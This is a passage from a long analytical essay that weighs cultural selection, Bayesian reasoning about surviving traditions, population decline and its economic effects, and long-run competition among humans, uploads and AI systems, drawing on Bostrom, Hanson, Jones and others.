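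Subjective selection need not replace Hayek's mechanism. *Subjective selection is a mechanistic and behaviorally integrative account of group-level selection* (2026) treats people's judgements as part of the process by which some groups do better than others. It also identifies a circularity in the claim that subjective selection explains cultural patterns. If the only evidence that people found a custom useful is that they kept it, its usefulness can't explain why they kept it. Researchers need separate evidence, such as what people say about the custom or whether they drop it when a better alternative becomes available.

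*Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026) accepts that Singh's model can explain why cultures converge, but argues that it cannot explain why they sometimes improve morally. The commentary's examples are the decline of cruel punishments and the extension of moral status to more people. It argues that in these cases people departed on principle from what served their own group, helped by empathy, reflection and supportive institutions. The abolition of the slave trade fits this description fairly well, because many British abolitionists had nothing to gain from it. A custom's usefulness to the people who could keep or end it is also weak evidence that it served everyone else. For example, Chinese girls of six had their feet bound without being asked whether it served their goals.

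### Whether survival is evidence of moral truth

A traditionalist might hope that survival shows more than practical benefit. Perhaps moral beliefs that have lasted for thousands of years are likely to be *true*. Philosophers who defend evolutionary debunking arguments reject this. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* sets out the common form of these arguments:

1. Natural selection explains why people hold a certain moral belief.
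2. Natural selection does not track moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks.
3. Therefore, people are not justified in holding the belief, at least if it is meant to state such a truth.

The reason for premise 2 is that selection favours whatever helps survival and reproduction. Parents who believe they ought to care for their children tend to raise more of them, whether or not the belief is true. Ruse's claim that morality is a useful illusion depends on the same reasoning.

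The argument extends from genes to customs. Raiders who believe that their neighbours' suffering doesn't matter may win more land for that reason, and the belief will spread with them. If selection among cultures favours beliefs for such effects, then a belief's fitness is very poor evidence that it is true. Such a belief may still be true, but a traditionalist must support it in some other way.

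One reply is that natural selection may not explain our moral beliefs. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* examines the philosopher Richard Joyce's proposal that humans evolved a special moral sense to help them resist the temptation to cheat. People also resist eating the food they have stored for winter, without believing that eating it would be immoral, so it is unclear why cooperation should need a special mechanism. The evidence that all children develop such a sense is also weak. Early studies found that American children could tell moral rules from conventions at about age three. Later research found that cultures differ in which rules they treat as moral, and some studies found that the ability to make the distinction appears as late as the late teens.

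This reply is a good defence of moral beliefs against Joyce, but it doesn't help show that their survival is evidence for them, because that would require selection to be connected with moral truth. If selection had little to do with our moral beliefs, their survival tells us even less about whether they are true.

Defenders of modern values can't appeal to success either. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies around the world have been converging on liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people are discovering these values are correct. Cofnas answers that self-interest draws many people to liberalism, and that richer and safer societies make it easier to feel empathy for others. If either process would have spread liberal values whether or not they were correct, their spread is no better evidence for them than long survival is for older values. The philosopher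 Nick Bostrom gives a related warning about inferring progress from our own past.

The debunking argument doesn't affect cases like manioc, where a tradition's survival is used only as evidence that it prevents poisoning, not that poisoning is bad. Selection plausibly responds to whether a practice prevents poisoning.

### How far survival should move the odds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much survival should count. Let B mean that a custom does more good than harm, and S that it has survived:

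P(B|S) = P(S|B) × P(B) / [P(S|B) × P(B) + P(S|not B) × P(not B)]

- **P(B)** is the probability that the custom is helpful, before we take its survival into account.
- **P(S|B)** is the probability that a helpful custom lasts.
- **P(S|not B)** is the probability that a harmful custom lasts.
- **P(B|S)** is the probability that the custom is helpful, given that it has lasted.

Suppose that of 1,000 new customs, 500 are helpful and 500 are harmful. If helpful customs last with probability 0.6 and harmful ones with probability 0.4, then 300 helpful and 200 harmful customs survive. A surviving custom has a 60 percent chance of being helpful, only slightly better than the 50 percent it started with. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then 450 helpful and 50 harmful customs survive, and the chance is 90 percent. So even if helpful customs usually last, survival is strong evidence that a custom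 is helpful only if harmful ones usually die out.

The starting odds matter too. Suppose only one new custom in five is helpful, as might be true if most changes to a working tradition make it worse. If helpful customs survive with probability 0.9 and harmful ones with probability 0.1, a survivor has a 69 percent chance of being helpful. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the chance is 27 percent, so the custom is still probably harmful even though its survival counts in its favour.

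Long survival is much stronger evidence than short survival only if each century is a fresh test. If customs had to pass the weaker test again every century, about 39 of the 500 helpful ones and 5 of the 500 harmful ones would remain after five centuries, and a survivor's chance of being helpful would be 88 percent. But a custom that rulers enforced in the first century will probably survive the second for the same reason. Foot-binding lasted ten centuries, but this was closer to passing one test than ten.

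Knowing why a custom lasted can therefore change the estimate more than knowing how long. Suppose people enforce half of the helpful customs and half of the harmful ones by punishing anyone who breaks them. Helpful customs last with probability 0.9 whether or not people enforce them. Harmful customs last with probability 0.9 if people enforce them and 0.1 if they don't.

| | Helpful survivors | Harmful survivors | Chance that a survivor is helpful |
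|---|---|---|---|
| Customs that people enforce | 225 | 225 | 50% |
| Customs that people are free to drop | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| All customs together | 450 | 250 | 64% |

In this example, the survival of an enforced custom is no evidence in its favour. The same reasoning applies to the common argument that a burdensome custom must have a large benefit, or people would have given it up. The burden strengthens the case for a benefit only if the people who bear it could give up the custom.

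Even a 90 percent chance that a custom does more good than harm doesn't settle whether to keep it, since a new arrangement might do better. A reformer should also ask what happens if the estimate is wrong. A town can try new opening hours for its shops and go back to the old ones in a month. Henrich's Tukanoan mother couldn't have learned from a month's trial, because the harm would have taken years to appear. Where direct measurement is possible, it is better than either trial or tradition, and once a chemist has measured the cyanide in the bread, the recipe's age adds almost no evidence about whether the bread is safe.

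### Questions to ask of a tradition

The answers below show why manioc processing deserves more trust than foot-binding did, and where early parenthood, the critic's example, falls between them.

| Question | The last steps of manioc processing | Foot-binding | Early parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people without the custom do worse? | Probably, through slow poisoning | No. The Manchus didn't bind feet, and they ruled China for over 250 years | Villages with few births probably did, while many children died |
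| Could people who disliked it stop? | Yes | Only by risking a daughter's marriage | Seldom, with little contraception and strong social pressure |
| Who gained, and who paid? | The same families did both | Households gained and daughters paid | Parents and villages gained, while mothers bore most of the danger |
| Could it have lasted without a hidden benefit? | Perhaps, for the taste | Yes, as a marriage convention | Yes, because few couples could prevent births |
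| Do the conditions that made it useful still hold? | Yes, wherever people eat bitter manioc | No | Only in part, now that few children die |
| Can anyone measure the benefit directly? | Yes, by testing for cyanide | Yes, in household income, along with the injuries | Some of it, such as how much help young grandparents give |
| If giving it up is a mistake, how soon will people know? | After years or decades | Within a generation | After two or three generations |

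## Judge falling fertility by fitness and by other standards

It may take two or three generations to find out whether giving up early parenthood was a mistake, and the answer depends on the standard. Small families are maladaptive if fitness means how many descendants the parents have, as the Swedish records show. But if fitness means how societies fare against one another, small families have done little harm so far. Neither finding settles whether a world with fewer people would be worse.

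### Fewer people and lower fitness are different complaints

Suppose two groups have 500 couples each. Couples in the first group have one child and couples in the second have two, so the next generation has 500 people from the first group and 1,000 from the second. If both birth rates doubled, the next generation would have 1,000 and 2,000. There would be twice as many people, but the first group would still make up a third of the total.

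A critic who cares only about relative fitness has no reason to prefer either outcome, but someone worried about depopulation has a strong reason to. Conversely, if the Amish replaced everyone else, the world's population would recover and the worry about depopulation would end, but Hanson would still regret the loss of open inquiry. The two complaints coincide only at extinction, when no group persists.

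### Ten billion lives or four billion

One hypothetical world has 10 billion people with a lifetime welfare of 5 each, and another has 4 billion people with a welfare of 8 each. Zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Standard | What it compares | Better world |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fitness | Each group's share of the population | Neither, if the shares are the same |
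| Total welfare | 50 billion units against 32 billion | The larger |
| Average welfare | 5 against 8 | The smaller |
| Person-affecting views | Whether anyone is worse off in one world than in the other | The smaller, for people who would exist in both |
| Reproductive freedom | How people came to have the number of children they did | Depends on the history |
| What people want | Whether they had the families they hoped for | Depends on their wishes |

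The smaller world's people would need a welfare of 12.5 each to match the larger world's total. But anyone who ranks worlds by total welfare must also prefer 100 billion people at 0.6, whose lives are barely worth living, to 10 billion at 5, because 60 is more than 50. Derek Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. Ranking by average welfare avoids this but has a different problem. If a billion people at 7 joined the 4 billion at 8 and harmed nobody, the average would fall to 7.8, so the change would count as bad even though every new life was very good.

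Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, the extra 6 billion people lose nothing if nobody ever conceives them, and the 4 billion who would exist either way gain 3 units each in the smaller world. But this comparison works only if the same 4 billion people exist in both worlds. When couples delay children or have none, different people are born, and they later meet different partners. After a few generations hardly anyone would exist in both worlds, and a strict person-affecting view could not rank them. It would still count harm to people alive now, such as a retired man with nobody to look after him.

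These snapshots understate what is at stake for total welfare, because a shrinking population need not stop at 4 billion. If women have 1.6 children on average and all the children survive, each generation is four-fifths the size of the last. Starting from 10 billion, all the generations together would never total more than 50 billion lives. A steady population of 10 billion would reach that number in five generations. Even if everyone in the shrinking world had a welfare level of 8 and everyone in the steady world had 5, the steady world would have produced more total welfare by the end of the sixth generation.

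The choice between 5 and 8 also assumes that people in a smaller population live better. If their average welfare were 4 instead of 8, the larger population would have higher total and average welfare, and much of the philosophical dispute would stop mattering. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the economic effects of population size.

### Free choice and the families people want

The standard of reproductive freedom concerns how a birth rate comes about. By this standard, a rate of 1.6 that couples chose is better than a rate of 2.1 that a government forced on them. But even when the government leaves couples alone, they aren't always free to have the family they want. A couple who want two children may be able to afford housing for only one.

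The American Spectator's *Desired Fertility Is Too Low to Avoid Depopulation* describes two children as the new ideal around the world. If Americans share that ideal, their fertility rate of 1.6 leaves a gap of about 0.4 children per woman. This estimate is rough, because postponing births lowers the yearly rate and people may not plan to have the number of children they consider ideal. An average gap can also hide how many women have more or fewer children than they wanted. If three women in ten have one child fewer than they wanted and one in ten has one more, the average gap is only 0.2, although four in ten did not have the number they wanted.

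Unwanted childlessness is a good reason to criticise a society, and that reason doesn't depend on fitness. But giving people the children they want might not stop the decline. If Americans had as many children as they want, fertility there would rise to 2.0, still slightly below replacement. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* reports survey figures in which the share of young women in China who want no children rose from about 5 percent in 2012 to 47 percent in 2023. If those women remain childless, the other 53 percent would need about four children each to replace the population.

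Very low fertility in China would then be no fault by the standard of what people want, provided the answers reflect settled wishes and not long working hours or expensive flats. Hanson could object that people learned these wishes from the culture he is criticising. They did, but people also learned the wish for large families from a culture.

### *After the Spike*

The best-known recent case against depopulation, *After the Spike* (2025) by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, doesn't use the fitness standard. The "spike" is the steep rise and then steep fall of world population on a long-term graph. According to a review quoted by The Dangerous Economist (2025), if the whole world had the American fertility rate of 1.6, its population would peak at 10.2 billion in 2080 and then decline without settling at 6, 4 or 2 billion.

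Spears and Geruso regard people as a resource, because people find cures, invent machines and work out how to pollute less. According to the summary by Penguin, the book's British publisher, having fewer people would make poverty, disease and injustice harder to escape. In an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper* (2023), they also argued that a large population might survive a disaster that would wipe out a small one. They want the world's population to stabilise and hope that easing the burdens on parents will help.

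Crooked Timber's *A book review from Inside Story* (2025) points out that a fall in population towards zero is inevitable only if fertility stays below replacement indefinitely. Spears and Geruso rely on a statistical estimate that gives a 90 percent chance of fertility staying that low until at least 2300. In a hostile review, *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf replies that hardly anyone has ever made a successful hundred-year prediction about social behaviour. He imagines about 4 billion people in 2175 living among buildings and roads made for 10 billion, and thinks they might well respond to the extra space by having slightly larger families.

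*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) gives some evidence against this. Where the number of children women have over their lives has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. This makes low fertility likely in the coming decades, but it is much weaker evidence about 2300, because nobody has seen what people do after a century of worldwide decline.

Karpf also complains that every argument in the book for a stable population would equally support an enormous one. He is right about the argument from total welfare, since 20 billion people with a welfare of 4 each have more in total than 10 billion with 5 each. But the practical arguments don't require endless growth. A complex economy may need several billion people, and a safe margin against disaster may need more. Spears and Geruso can therefore defend stability as long as they don't rest their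 whole case on the value of additional lives.

Other reviewers accepted different parts of the book. Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* (2025) found the book's population projection plausible but was not convinced that the outcome would be disastrous. Catholic World Report agreed that the decline was urgent but found the book's account of causes and cures less persuasive.

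### Ageing and public money

Karpf was surprised that Spears and Geruso left out what he considers the strongest argument for more births, the near-term strain of supporting many retired people with few workers. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) cites United Nations projections that the populations of China, Japan and South Korea will be 20 to 30 percent smaller in 2050 than in 2023, and that 30 to 40 percent of people there will be 65 or older.

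Suppose each retired person receives half of a worker's wage, funded by taxes on workers. With three workers per retired person, the tax is 17 percent of wages. With one and a half, it is 33 percent, and workers' after-tax pay is a fifth lower. Wage growth of 1 percent a year would make up that loss in about 22 years. Since ageing on this scale takes decades, after-tax pay could keep rising, although more slowly than workers had expected. Countries that age while still poor have less to share out, and Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* notes that many countries now reach low fertility at an earlier stage of development than today's rich countries did.

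Wages may even grow faster because young workers are scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth from 1970 to 2020. One fewer birth a year per 100 people was associated with about 27 percent higher output per working-age adult, and total output was no lower. Places with fewer births also produced more patents for labour-saving technology, which suggests that firms responded to the shortage by replacing workers with machines.

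Deaths in the Second World War help separate the effects of an older workforce from those of a smaller population. Military deaths removed mostly young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. Countries with more military deaths later had higher output per worker, and countries with more civilian deaths had lower output. So a shortage of young workers seems to have encouraged new technology, and a smaller population alone did not.

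This is good evidence that an ageing country need not become poorer, but it doesn't show that a shrinking world would be fine. In 1950 fertility was above replacement in almost every country, so the main comparison is between fast-growing and slow-growing populations. The estimate for total output is also too imprecise to rule out an effect of about a quarter in either direction. And a country with few births could use inventions from elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, in its summary of the findings, asks whether China's investment in robots can make up for a working-age population that may fall from 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100.

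### Innovation in a shrinking world

Hanson's forecast that innovation will stop relies on a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A new vaccine recipe is as useful to a billion people as to a thousand, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, and more people produce more ideas. In one version of the model:

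growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

- ***A*** is the stock of ideas, which raises everyone's income.
- ***N*** is the population.
- ***α*** is how productive people are at finding ideas.
- ***λ*** is how strongly a larger population speeds up discovery. If it is below 1, doubling the population less than doubles the rate.
- ***β*** is how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows.

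A constant population keeps adding ideas, and income rises without limit, though ever more slowly. But if the population keeps falling, the flow of new ideas shrinks so fast that all future discoveries add up to a finite amount. Income per person then levels off while the population approaches zero, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

The figures below follow from his equations if the population falls by 1 percent a year, income per person initially grows by 1 percent a year, *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3. Each quantity starts at 100.

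| Years of decline | Population | Income per person | Total output | Yearly growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 50 | 61 | 130 | 79 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 37 | 143 | 52 | 0.13% |
| 200 | 14 | 153 | 21 | 0.04% |
| In the limit | 0 | 159 | 0 | 0% |

With other plausible values, income levels off about 90 percent above its starting point, and if ideas did not get harder to find, it would end up 170 percent higher. This is a mild disappointment by the standard of average welfare, since everyone is richer than people are today, but terrible by the standard of total welfare. A return to poverty would need something more, such as people forgetting what they know. Jones shows that income would fall if knowledge decayed at a steady rate, and he mentions Tasmania, whose isolated population lost technologies over thousands of years.

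Boyd and Richerson doubt that innovation depends so much on population size. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an interview in which Boyd says that progress now comes more from specialised institutions than from informal copying in villages. He thinks 10 billion is a lot of people and would worry more at 100,000. Richerson adds that formal education exposes an engineering student to far more technical knowledge than anyone could pick up informally. Hanson answered that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics.

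Boyd and Jones could both be right, over different periods. Better institutions raise *α*, so fewer people can make as many discoveries. A society could also put more of its people into research. In the version with *λ* at 1, tripling the share of people who do research would make up for about 110 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. But a society can't keep tripling that share, and unless *α* keeps rising, the population decline eventually outweighs these gains. Boyd and Richerson's doubts therefore matter a great deal for the next century.

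Jones's model casts doubt on one of Karpf's reassurances. Karpf says that having few children today does not prevent later generations from choosing larger families, whereas delay on climate change makes the problem harder. But in a fuller version of the model, where people decide how many children to have, delay can matter. One reason to have more people is that they contribute ideas. If a society waits until its stock of knowledge is huge and its population small, those extra ideas are worth so little that even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. Jones puts the point of no return at productivity growth of about 0.1 percent a year. In the simpler version in the table, growth takes almost 120 years to fall that far. People in the model could still have more children at that stage, but given the preferences Jones assumes, they would no longer have enough reason to.

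### What changes when AI does research

Jones said that his results were not a forecast and named AI as one way they could fail. If machines can find ideas, *N* is no longer just the number of people. Hanson granted that cheap human-level AI would let the economy keep growing but doubted that it would arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thought were left. That doubt is hard to maintain now that AI systems do research themselves.

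How much this helps depends on what economists call weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that tasks depend on one another, so even if some are done infinitely well, the rest still limit output. They calculate that if machines did half of all paid human work infinitely well, and that half made up a third of the economy, output would rise by only about 18 percent.

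The gains are much larger when machines also speed up research, because a richer economy can pay for more research, which makes it richer still. Suppose the research funded by a 1 percent rise in income eventually raises income by a further Φ percent. If Φ is below 1, each rise is smaller than the last, and lasting growth needs an outside source, which in this model is population growth. If Φ is above 1, each rise is larger than the last, and growth speeds up even without population growth.

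Jones and Tonetti estimated Φ in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, Φ is 0.95, and yearly growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, Φ is about 2. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and the model breaks down before 2060, when income becomes infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people.

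Both simulations assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year, so neither is a forecast for a shrinking world, but they do show what such a forecast depends on. The first estimate is so close to 1 that a small error would change whether population growth matters in the long run. It also assumes that AI will resemble earlier machines. AI that does research is a reason to expect a value closer to the second estimate, at least for discovery. Nursing and building may take longer to automate. If a few tasks always needed people, total output would eventually shrink along with the workforce, but income per person would not necessarily fall.

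Other models from 2026 also allow for growth with fewer people. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds that productivity and output can outpace a falling population if research is productive enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) finds a limit to the benefits of automating research. In its simulation, AI first helps researchers combine ideas from distant fields. Once AI does about 80 percent of the tasks, researchers start combining ideas from closer fields, and beyond some point further automation slows the growth of knowledge. This result depends on the simulation's particular equations, and it concerns how best to use AI, so it doesn't show that growth requires a larger population.

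AI therefore weakens the argument that the world needs more births to keep innovating. It doesn't affect the argument that additional happy lives are good in themselves, or change the fact that some people didn't have the children they wanted.

### The objection about women's freedom

One objection to a fitness standard is that it would justify keeping girls out of school or banning contraception, and many of Hanson's readers suspect that his argument leads there. On Overcoming Bias, one guessed that the values he considers maladaptive include late marriage, abortion, women's careers and secondary education, and thought he had not called for abolishing them because that would be so unpopular. Another agreed that reducing women's power would increase family size.

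The usual reply is that identifying a problem doesn't settle how to solve it. Another reader in the same discussion made this point, adding that an effective solution may not be the only one and may do harm of its own. This reader suggested reducing inequality so that parents would worry less about their children's place in society. Noahpinion's *Writing about fertility is really hard* takes a similar position. It treats population growth as economically important but holds that no government should interfere with the decision to have children.

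Whether the reply succeeds depends on what role fitness plays. Suppose one policy would raise fertility from 1.5 to 1.8 children per woman by making family homes cheaper, and another would raise it to 1.9 by closing secondary schools to girls. If fitness is the only standard, the second policy is better despite the harm to the girls, so the objection is decisive. If fitness matters only as a means to other things, or as one consideration among several, the critic can reject the second policy because of that harm.

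The risk of failure should not be the only reason to reject such a policy. Barring women from research, for instance, would halve the number of potential researchers, which in Jones's model does as much damage as about 70 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. That is a strong argument against barring them, but it would still be wrong to do so if AI did all the research.

The reply also has a practical weakness, because gentle remedies may not work well enough. Geruso and Spears report that policies to encourage births can greatly change the yearly figures without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Someone who is certain that fertility must rise may then turn to harsher measures. Karpf fears that even a liberal case for more births will mostly help politicians and donors with other aims. Anyone who makes such a case therefore has reason to say in advance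 which remedies they rule out, and to admit that fertility might stay low as a result.

Coercion also would not fix the problem Hanson sees. He regards low fertility as a symptom of cultural drift, which he blames partly on states that replaced many local cultures with a few national ones. A government that imposed a single pattern of family life on every woman would again be replacing local variety with a national standard.

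## Judge long-run selection among people and AI systems

Selection among human groups is slow because children take years to grow up. A computer program can copy itself in minutes, and so could an upload, a person recreated in software from a brain scan. If 1,000 uploads doubled in number every week, there would be about a billion after 20 weeks. An economy that doubled every year would grow by less than a third in that time.

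Competition from AI systems makes the fitness standard harder to accept. If small families are worse because they leave fewer successors, then software that copies itself faster than any family can grow seems better than every family. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must think something besides fitness matters.

### Bostrom's case against trusting evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that the past gives us good reason to expect evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, to keep leading in desirable directions. Mindless early life evolved into beings with consciousness, language and reason, and in the last few centuries people have come to live longer and know more.

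Part of this record would look the same however poor life's chances had been. Suppose life begins on a million planets and dies out on 99.9 percent of them before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the other 1,000 planets would all look back on an unbroken run of success, but they would be wrong to conclude that life usually does well. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. It weakens the evidence from the long evolution of intelligent life, but it has less bearing on recent progress. Intelligent observers already existed in 1700, and their existence didn't guarantee that their descendants would have vaccines.

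Bostrom's main objection applies to recent progress too, because a trend that has been reliable so far can still end. He describes two futures in which technology and complexity keep increasing while the things people care about disappear.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads outsource their own thinking because they can buy mental functions more cheaply than they can run them. They start by paying a specialist module to do their arithmetic, then buy in language, and finally leave decisions about their own lives to hired software. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves slowly lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be an enormously rich economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom objects to this because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth, not because the minds would be made of silicon.

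In the other future, which he calls "all work and no fun", the workers are still conscious, but love, jokes, games, art and parenthood have vanished because they no longer increase fitness. The fittest way to live is endless drudgery that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

These futures seem far-fetched partly because life today is so comfortable. Bostrom traces that comfort to an evolutionary disequilibrium. People haven't evolved to want as many descendants as possible in modern conditions. If they had, men would be eager to donate to sperm banks. Human reproduction is also slow. These two limits let the economy grow faster than the population, which makes people richer on average. Neither limit would apply to uploads who wanted copies of themselves, and average income would fall until they could no longer afford to copy themselves often.

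Play and art might survive as displays, much as peacocks keep their cumbersome tails to attract mates. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads may reproduce by copying instead. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly can check its abilities more easily, just as lenders today prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of wealth. And a surviving display might have no value in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

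Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either future. The possibility of these futures is enough to judge the fitness standard, because the outsourcers would be fitter than the people they replaced, but hardly anyone would call their world better.

Bostrom argues that being fitter does not make agents deserve the world's resources. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good. Ruse makes the same point by comparing the AIDS virus with the gorilla, and it applies to software as well as to germs.

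### Two ways to lose

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and keep doing things for their own sake. More efficient rivals could take the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents died out, or the eudaemonic agents could keep their numbers while their share of the total population shrank. If a million of them lived on undisturbed while their rivals grew from one million to 999 million, their share would fall from 50% to 0.1%.

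Bostrom thinks even the milder outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives. The eudaemonic agents' falling share matters only as a sign of these lost opportunities. He accepts that some unconscious agents could be useful neighbours. For example, robots that owned property and felt nothing might reduce the eudaemonic agents' share but still leave them with more resources than before. Bostrom's standard would count this as a gain for the eudaemonic agents, even though their relative fitness had fallen.

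### Changing what is fit

One possible remedy is to stop harmful variants from arising. Uploads could check every copy against the original before running it. But minds also change as they learn, add new abilities and combine with others, and some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves. Preventing every dangerous change might require banning all experimentation, which Bostrom says would result in a "fossilized" world.

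He prefers to change which traits selection favours. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people outsourced only the tasks where doing so brought the largest gains. He doubts that private spending would be enough, even if most people wanted eudaemonic life to continue. Stronger agents might steal from weaker ones, later generations might care less, and each person would be tempted to leave the expense to others.

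A local tax slows growth. Suppose eudaemonic agents get 4 percent richer each year and outsourcers get 10 percent richer. If they start with equal wealth, the eudaemonic agents own only about 6 percent of the total after fifty years. A yearly transfer of 3 percent of the outsourcers' wealth would let both groups grow by 7 percent and keep equal shares. But a rival country that started with the same total wealth, all owned by untaxed outsourcers, would be four times as rich as the taxing country after fifty years and sixteen times as rich after a century.

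Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. It could leave most of life alone, and because it would have no rivals, it could grow more slowly without being overtaken.

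A singleton is also dangerous because it has no rivals. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent, though he treats what to do now as a separate question. People under a bad government today can often see that another country does better, and some can move there. Under a singleton they could do neither, because there would be no other government to compare it with or move to. If its rulers were wrong about which minds are conscious, they could tax the wrong ones for ever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares much of Bostrom's worry, but points out that people tend to compare free competition with their favourite form of control, when they might get a much worse one.

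Hanson's *On Evolved Values* raises another difficulty. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour whoever is best at winning its approval. A subsidy for conscious minds would then reward minds that persuade officials they are conscious, whether or not they are. Bostrom's remedy needs a test of consciousness that applicants can't learn to fake, and no such test exists.

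### Hanson's forecast about evolved values

Selection has so far given people a mix of desires that used to lead to descendants, such as those for food, sex, status and the company of children. Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, people's descendants will directly and consciously value having more descendants. He expects this simpler arrangement to win because, in a changing environment, a creature that knows it wants descendants can find new ways to have them, while one with a fixed set of desires may go on doing what no longer works. He thinks this applies to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and to whole communities that reproduce as units. He finds the prediction one of the most disturbing in any theory he knows.

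People are clearly not like that yet. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, imagines someone offering to kill you now and turn your atoms into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. People who valued genetic fitness above all would welcome the offer, but almost everyone would find it horrible. Soares also doubts that parents would stop loving children who moved into silicon and left their genomes behind. Since the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have held that minds contain many separate adaptations for tasks such as finding food and caring for kin, and no general wish to maximise fitness.

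Hanson can accept all this, because his forecast is about what further selection would produce. But calculating the effects of every choice on distant descendants takes time and often goes wrong, which is a harder problem for him. A parent who loves a child can act at once. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, describes human values as rules of thumb that spare people from working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. Minds with far more computing power might not need such rules. Hanson's forecast is therefore more plausible for very capable AI systems than for people, at least while those systems compete with one another.

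Hanson's forecast doesn't show that descendants *ought* to value having descendants. Someone convinced by it might see it as a reason to help their own descendants prosper or to support Bostrom's singleton.

Hanson has other reasons besides the risk of decay for opposing a halt to evolution. A halt would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it could work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens, who would have kept competing. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases more of Hanson's reasons from a debate with the AI researcher Katja Grace. According to Lantz, Hanson divides civilisations into "loud" ones that spread through space and "quiet" ones that stay at home to keep their values from changing. He prefers the loud future even though its inhabitants would seem very strange to people now. He also thinks it unfair to decide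 for them, as if the engineers of 1960 had decided what every later computer could be.

The value of a larger civilisation and the freedom of later generations are both considerations separate from fitness. Hanson showed how he weighs them in answers that Econlib (2016) published, where he scored possible futures from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally. A future that reaches uploads, which he calls "ems", gets a 5 because civilisation then has a decent chance of continuing. If all biological humans died out a year later, the score would fall only to 4.9. He stressed that he was an expert on facts and not on values. Anyone who puts more weight on the lives of existing people will want a much larger deduction.

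Hanson compares open competition with a halt to evolution, while Bostrom wants a third option, in which evolution continues under rules that favour conscious life. Neither writer has much evidence on whether a government could keep such rules in place for thousands of years without clever agents learning to exploit them.

### AI as a cure for cultural drift

Hanson worries that selection on shared norms has become too weak to prevent cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that AI could strengthen this selection again. Most people don't want markets to control more of human life, but they seem to mind less if markets control the lives of AIs. Firms could then compete by running AI systems with different cultures, and this competition might be strong enough to end the drift.

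Hanson thinks two attitudes could interfere with selection among AIs. If people love AIs too much, they may grant AIs rights that protect them from the market. If people fear AIs too much, they may require every system to follow human culture, which he thinks is drifting. He hopes people will regard AIs as neither sacred nor satanic.

His essay *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, from May 2026, gives this hope a longer history. By "good" he means following norms that hold back dangerous competition, and by "evil" he means competing for power in spite of them. The quotation marks are his, and they warn readers that he may not endorse the labels. He argues that selection has usually been strongest where behaviour was most "evil":

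- Predators evolved bigger brains than their prey.
- Foragers became clever by plotting with allies while they pretended to serve the whole band.
- War drove cultural evolution among farmers.
- Capitalism has driven it in the industrial era.

In his account, nations began to restrain capitalism around 1900, and activists have restrained both nations and capitalism since the Second World War. As a result, norms outside the market have drifted. He expects capitalism to bring these norms back under control eventually, though perhaps only after the present civilisation has fallen. Because capitalists own and shape AI systems, AI offers some hope of a faster and cleaner transition. He suggests arrangements such as running governments for profit or having investors pay parents to raise profitable children.

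Fitness is again a means to preserving things such as open inquiry. Hanson rejects the idea of a world government protecting shared values, because those values change so fast that he doesn't consider them precious. But a value can change quickly and still be worth keeping.

One reader of his post on AI asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without people. The same reader pointed out that "adaptive" was now being applied to yet another thing, an AI system that gets copied because it earns money for its owner. Markets select directly for profit, and modern market societies have very low birth rates.

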